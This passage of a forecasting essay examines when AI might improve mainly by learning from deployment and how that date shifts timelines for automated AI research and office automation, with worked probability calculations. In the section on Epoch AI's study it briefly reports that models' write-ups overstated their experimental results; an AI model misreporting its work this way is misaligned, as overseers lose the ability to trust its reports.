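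If the public sees no sign that the forecast came true, that would count against it, because Douglas made it alongside predictions about what ordinary businesses would see that year. Anthropic could still have something working inside the company.

### January 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't release the model whose weights it updates daily, so an observer should expect to hear nothing next month whether the forecast is right or wrong.

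Only a disclosure could confirm that AI has started improving mainly by learning from its own work when it happens. An evaluator with inside access could report how often a lab updates its internal models, or an employee could leak that information. More likely, a company will describe in 2028 how it trained a model in 2027, and forecasters will check their predicted dates afterward.

Showing that the prediction had failed would be even harder. At the pace the authors have estimated, the date could slip as far as December 2027, so one month without evidence of the change would not refute the prediction. It would look wrong if, by the end of 2027, labs were still describing separate long training runs for each model, with no sign of frequent updates in between.

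If a lab confirmed that it updates its model daily, it would be useful to ask what it trains on each day, because the model in the scenario learns mostly from synthetic data.

### The end of 2027

Patel's sketch should leave the most public evidence, because customers would notice the change. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site he writes that "every time you interact with AI, it'll be smarter". A user could give an AI the same difficult task in March and June and get a clearly better result without choosing a new version, and companies would have good reason to advertise that.

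For the end-of-2027 date to hold, by the middle of that year at least one leading lab would have to be updating a general-purpose model from live use every few weeks or faster. The lab would also need permission to learn from a substantial amount of professional work, and at least some of its customers would have to be able to leave an agent working for days and then judge the result. If none of this has happened by then, the date is unlikely to hold, because the pooled data will still have to accumulate and then contribute more to the model's improvement than everything else.

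Meeting those conditions would show that the loop exists, but not that it will be the main way AI gets better, as Patel claims. Cursor has had such a loop since 2025, and its measured effects are small. A published comparison is the only sign in the table that could confirm Patel's claim by itself. Without one, we would have to rely on a combination of signs, such as a lab using fewer artificial tasks, having more professional users than its rivals and pulling steadily ahead of them with similar computing power.

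Evidence against it could come sooner and be easier to gather. If a frozen model with good notes keeps matching its updated successor on long jobs, the updates are adding little for customers. If labs keep crediting each improvement to new base models and longer reinforcement learning runs, as SpaceXAI did in September, that shows what they think is working.

### What internal use could hide

AI companies use their own models long before customers do, and nothing in their terms of service limits what they learn from that use. Models can also learn more from staff than from most customers, because staff work on hard problems, they can tell when an answer is wrong, and their employer can ask them to rate answers.

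A lab's own use of agents could supply a large volume of training material. Suppose 2,000 employees each run agents that process 20 million tokens a day, 250 days a year. That is 10 trillion tokens a year, equal to the minimum Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5's training text. These numbers are invented, and most of the tokens would come from agents rereading the same files. Still, a lab could have plenty of material without a billion users, and outsiders would see only that each new model was better than the last.

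One respondent to the 2026 survey suggested that the field might be much closer to continual learning than people imagine, because agents inside the labs may already share a great deal through code and skill files. A lab's agents could become much more useful to the lab this way while the model's weights stayed the same, and customers who received the model without the files would not see the improvement.

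Cursor's agent-built practice environments are a borderline case. Its engineers used the previous model to make material that trained the next one, so in a literal sense the data came from a model in use. But counting this as learning from deployment would make the milestone almost meaningless, because every lab now uses AI to prepare training data. It makes more sense to count such material as laboratory practice and reserve deployment for sessions in which the model was doing somebody's actual work, including an AI researcher's ordinary work with an agent.

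The companies could settle much of this without revealing their methods. They already report the size of their training text to the European Union in broad bands. They could similarly report how often they changed an internal model's weights in the past year, and whether data from real work supplied less than a tenth of the measured improvement, between a tenth and a half, or more than half. METR or another evaluator with inside access could check the answers against the company's records.

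## Working out how much the date changes AI timelines

Most people who ask when AI will learn on the job also want to know when it will reach a bigger milestone, such as doing most office work or outperforming human experts in every field. Forecasters disagree about how much the second date depends on the first. They are mostly discussing human-like learning, not the main-driver milestone.

### A gate, a by-product or an unnecessary step

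In June 2025, Patel thought AI would have to learn the way humans do before it could take over most office jobs. If AI progress had stopped that month, he thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away. He blamed the slow uptake of AI in large companies on the models' limitations rather than on stodgy managers. Models could do many tasks fairly well, but they couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful.

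Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him the opposite on his podcast. Bricken argued that even if progress stalled, data on each white-collar task would be so valuable and so easy to collect that "we should expect to see them automated within the next five years". On this view AI doesn't need to learn on the job, because a company can teach it the job once, beforehand, for all employers. People who think long context windows and good notes are enough reach the same conclusion for a different reason.

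Bricken and Patel disagree about what a job consists of. Data collected in advance will cover a job if its tasks hardly vary between employers, but not if it consists mostly of small judgements peculiar to one workplace, like the biologist's reading of her own laboratory's slides. Nobody can check Patel's figure of a quarter, because progress didn't stop. AI companies' revenue has grown enormously while their models' weights stayed fixed during use, which fits Bricken's view. Employment has hardly changed, as Patel would expect, but slow adoption would also explain that.

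Kokotajlo's reply to Patel, which gives even odds by the end of 2028, treats learning as a by-product of automated research. He expects that once AI has automated coding, it will speed up the rest of AI research, and inventions that seem due in 2032 will arrive later in the year that coding is automated. If he is right, someone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy should watch coding and research, because learning will follow them.

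Greenblatt had a further objection to the gate. In mid-2025, AIs doing software engineering on their own couldn't match a person who had three hours for the task. People learn little about an employer in three hours, so something else must have been holding the AIs back, and he thought they were mostly bad agents or confused. That argument is weaker now. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast that by the end of this year AIs would succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that take people years. As AIs stop failing for other reasons, a lack of learning could become the main obstacle in the jobs that remain.

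### Greenblatt's order of events

Greenblatt has two reasons for expecting automated AI research before human-level sample efficiency. One is that companies can work around inefficient learning by building many practice environments, using a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and training one model on far more data than any person sees before running many copies of it. These methods suit AI research better than most jobs because so much of that research happens on computers the company controls.

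His other reason is arithmetic. In June 2025 he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, against his estimate of 3 × 10²³ for a human lifetime:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If an AI learned as much as a person does from the same experience and the same amount of computation, one training run could give it the equivalent of 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that such an AI would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Replacing a company's researchers requires a much less capable AI, so it should happen earlier.

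He also says no explosion would follow if an AI could match a person's sample efficiency only by using far more computation on each experience. If it needed 10,000 times as much as a brain does, one lifetime of learning would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, as much as three whole training runs. Gou and colleagues' experiments point in this direction, since their model retained more from the same attempts when the teacher used more computation on them. Human-like learning could therefore come before automated research, but be slow and expensive.

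Greenblatt's argument concerns the best human learners, but an AI that learned only as well as an average new employee would pass the gate. In 2025, he and Patel didn't disagree much about the date either. Greenblatt's median for "things going crazy" was also about 2032, but they disputed the order in which things would happen.

### What Patel changed in November 2026

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has since accepted something close to that order. Earlier this year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, or plausibly in 2027.

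Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that the gaps in models' basic learning abilities "do in fact impair their productivity". But he no longer expects those gaps to hold back AI research for long. For forecasting superintelligence, that view is much nearer to Kokotajlo's 2025 position than to his own from that year.

Others doubt that automated research would take AI that far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that evidence of faster AI research shows only that AI research is being automated, not that the resulting AI would go on to beat experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines tend to think this later step has to wait for things outside the lab, such as data from other fields. Tadepalli finds that generally plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue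 for it.

An AI company might automate its own research in 2027 and still lack the experience its AI would need to excel in hospitals, courts and sales offices. Learning from deployment is one of the main ways it could get that experience.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) doubts an earlier step in Kokotajlo's argument. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run AI training across many chips. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, automated coding could save researchers a great deal of work without producing an AI that learns as people do.

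### The Automated Coder dates

Kokotajlo's chain starts with coding, so his forecast of learning depends on when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. He and his co-authors have revised that date several times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The 2026 updates have all moved the other way:

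| Update | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, Lifland's mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: median October 2027 in the version based on coding speed; Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all the authors expect it in 2027 |

The October 2027 figure, which a reader quoted to the AI Futures Project from the model's website, has a wide range. The model gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

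The AI Futures Project also published a simpler calculation in August, and it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling the speed of coding at the leading companies, and that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months. He put the Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

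which leads to about May 2028. The full model allows the doubling time to shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

A reader objected that speeding up programmers isn't the same as replacing them, since an AI could make a team 20 times faster and still produce nothing without the team. The reply on the site was that AIs will take on more and more of the work until they do all of it. That may be true of writing code, but knowing why a company's software is the way it is, which people mostly learn on the job, could be among the last parts AIs take over.

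The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such a system would also have to write the code, so a 2027 date implies the Automated Coder by then. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

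Their main reason is METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Other forecasters moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". Earlier in the year, a Redwood Research estimate put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about twice what its author had believed before. Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

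These dates give little information about AI learning from its own work. The August update describes the AI Futures Project's model at length and doesn't mention continual learning. The model combines computing power and better algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute, and derives AI's abilities from that, so a method for learning on the job could enter only as one more algorithmic improvement. The model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland suspected that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on.

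The model has Kokotajlo's view of learning built in, so it would give the same dates even if a lack of on-the-job experience were going to hold AI back. Its 2027 forecast is therefore no evidence against that possibility.

### Could AI invent the missing method?

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, comes closest to testing the by-product view directly. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, Sol would have reached 43 and Fable 5 about 40.4.

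A way of learning on the job would probably be a training method too, so this result is evidence against the view that mid-2026 models will find one by themselves. It is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo, who expects the discovery only after AI has matched the best coders and taken over research. The comparison also sets a high bar for the models, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, whereas many human research projects produce no gain at all.

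Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so we can't tell from their results whether they could have invented it. They still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that finding the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is the weakness in self-checking that Greenblatt described. If the AI researchers in an automated laboratory can't tell a failed experiment from a successful one, running a thousand experiments mostly produces more reports for people to check.

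AI can still speed up research a lot while people choose the ideas, as METR seems to have found at Anthropic. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and his estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

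A short calculation shows how large a speed-up the by-product view needs. Suppose that researchers working at the ordinary pace would achieve human-like learning in mid-2032, and that AI takes over research in mid-2028. That leaves four years of work at the ordinary pace. At 1.7 times that pace, the work would take about 2.4 years and finish in late 2030. Finishing within a year would require four times the ordinary pace, and finishing by the end of 2028 would require eight times.

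Kokotajlo expects the speed-up to grow quickly once AI does all the research, so it could exceed today's 1.7. But an eightfold speed-up is far above anything METR estimated. Some of the work also wouldn't go faster with more researchers. For example, testing whether a model still remembers a client's preferences after six months takes six months, unless someone finds a reliable shortcut.

### A worked example

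The three views imply different dates for an AI that can do most office work. On the gate view, it arrives once both automated research and human-like learning exist. On the other two views, automated research is enough. For simplicity, this comparison ignores the months AI researchers would need to deliver human-like learning as a by-product.

This example assumes that automated research arrives in mid-2028 and compares an early date for human-like learning, the end of 2027, with a late one, mid-2032. On the by-product view, mid-2032 represents when human researchers would have developed human-like learning without AI.

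| View | If learning comes early | If learning comes late | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Mid-2028 | Mid-2032 | 4 years |
| By-product | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | None |
| Not needed | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | None |

Someone who gives the gate view 40% credence, and splits the other 60% between the other two, should expect a late date for learning to delay office automation by

0.4 × 4 years + 0.6 × 0 years = 1.6 years

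Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that he had moved his Automated Coder median by about that much in a single update, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date when AI starts to improve mainly by learning from its own work therefore matters, but it changes timelines no more than a quarter's news about coding does.

The result also depends on when AI automates research:

| Automated research | Delay on the gate view | Delay at 40% credence |
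|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 4.5 years | 1.8 years |
| Mid-2028 | 4 years | 1.6 years |
| Mid-2030 | 2 years | 0.8 years |
| Mid-2033 | None | None |

People who expect automated AI research soonest therefore have the most reason to care whether the gate exists. If they are right about research but wrong about the gate, their forecasts for the wider economy could be more than four years too early. Someone who expects automated research in the mid-2030s can mostly ignore the question, because human-like learning would probably have arrived by then.

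The 40% credence is invented, and the small 2026 survey does little to improve on it. Four of its six respondents thought the first transformative AIs would probably be continual learners. Anyone who believes in the gate would give that answer, but so could Kokotajlo, who expects learning to arrive at about the same time as transformative AI. The answers therefore count mainly against the view that AI doesn't need learning, and even against that view they are weak evidence, because only six people answered and good notes can count as continual learning under the survey's reworded definition.

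After November, 40% looks high for the claim that poor learning will hold back AI research, since Patel now expects automated research soon. It looks more reasonable for Tadepalli's version, in which AI progresses quickly through AI research and then runs short of experience in other fields.

### Why a full calculation uses distributions

The figure of 1.6 years is an average of two very different futures. In the example, AI that can do most office work arrives in either mid-2028 or mid-2032, so the average date, early 2030, matches neither future. At 40% credence in the gate, a late date for learning leaves the median in mid-2028. Once the credence passes 50%, the median jumps four years to mid-2032.

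Using single dates can also underestimate the wait when two uncertain events must both happen. Suppose automated research is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2032, and so is human-like learning. Each has an average date of 2030, so a calculation with averages puts the end of the wait in 2030. But if the two dates are independent, both events happen in 2028 only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one happens in 2032, so the wait ends in 2031 on average.

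If the two dates move together, so that an early breakthrough in research brings an early breakthrough in learning, the average goes back to 2030. Kokotajlo's by-product view is a strong form of this. A forecaster who accepts it only in part could treat the dates as partly linked.

An advance that misses the years of fast growth in computing power may also slip by much more than the original delay. Patel argued in 2025 that AI progress had relied on computing power for training growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would keep this from lasting beyond 2030. A 64-fold increase takes three years at fourfold annual growth but six at twofold. A reply on the AI Futures Project's site gives the same reason for the long late tail in the project's forecasts, since computing power and the number of human researchers grow more and more slowly in the later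 years of its model.

For these reasons, it is often more useful to ask for the chance of something happening by a given year. Take a 60% chance of automated research by the start of 2030, which is what Halstead gave the easier Automated Coder milestone in August. Keep 40% credence in the gate. If human-like learning has a 30% chance of arriving in time, given that automated research has, then the chance of AI that can do most office work is

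0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If learning has an 80% chance of arriving in time, the result is 55%. This very large change of opinion about learning moves the result by 12 percentage points.

The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, look closer as probabilities than as medians. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil puts it at around 20%, which both agreed wasn't a huge difference. Yet Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Part of that gap comes from comparing different events, but much of it arises because someone can give an event a 20% chance of happening very soon and still have a median many years away.

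### How fast things would go afterwards

Patel thought AI progress could speed up once human-like learning arrives, whereas the example treats its arrival as the end of the wait. In 2025 he described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of one model pool what they learn in different jobs, even if AI does no AI research. No person can combine the experience of a surgeon, an accountant and a site manager in this way. If 10,000 copies each worked for a year, the shared model would have 10,000 years of experience, equal to 250 human careers of 40 years.

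If learning arrived in 2032 instead of 2028, models would already be better and in use at many more firms, so the economy might change faster afterward. Suppose the change takes three years if AI passes the gate in mid-2028, but only one if it passes in mid-2032. The change would be complete in mid-2031 in the first case and mid-2033 in the second. The delay on the gate view would shrink from four years to two, and the expected delay at 40% credence would shrink from 1.6 years to 0.8.

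Diminishing returns, which Patel himself expected in December 2025, are one thing that could slow the explosion. If each tenfold increase in copies added the same amount of new knowledge, a million copies would learn only twice as much as a thousand. Giving the copies harder work could offset this, but only as fast as customers trusted AI with it.

Running more copies of a model also doesn't make real-world results arrive sooner. A thousand AI lawyers can work on a thousand cases at once, but each still has to wait for its verdict. If it takes two years to find out whether a lesson was right, the model can go through only five rounds of such lessons in a decade, however many copies it has. AI would therefore improve faster in fields where results come quickly.

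Greenblatt's warning about how much computation learning may need could matter most. Cotra's rough figure for a brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, takes 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. The computation in a training run of 10²⁷ operations could then support about 280,000 AI employees learning for six months each. If human-like learning took 1,000 times as much computation as a brain uses, the same amount would support only 280. A company would then probably reserve full learning for a few copies in jobs whose lessons many customers would pay for, and have the rest rely on notes.
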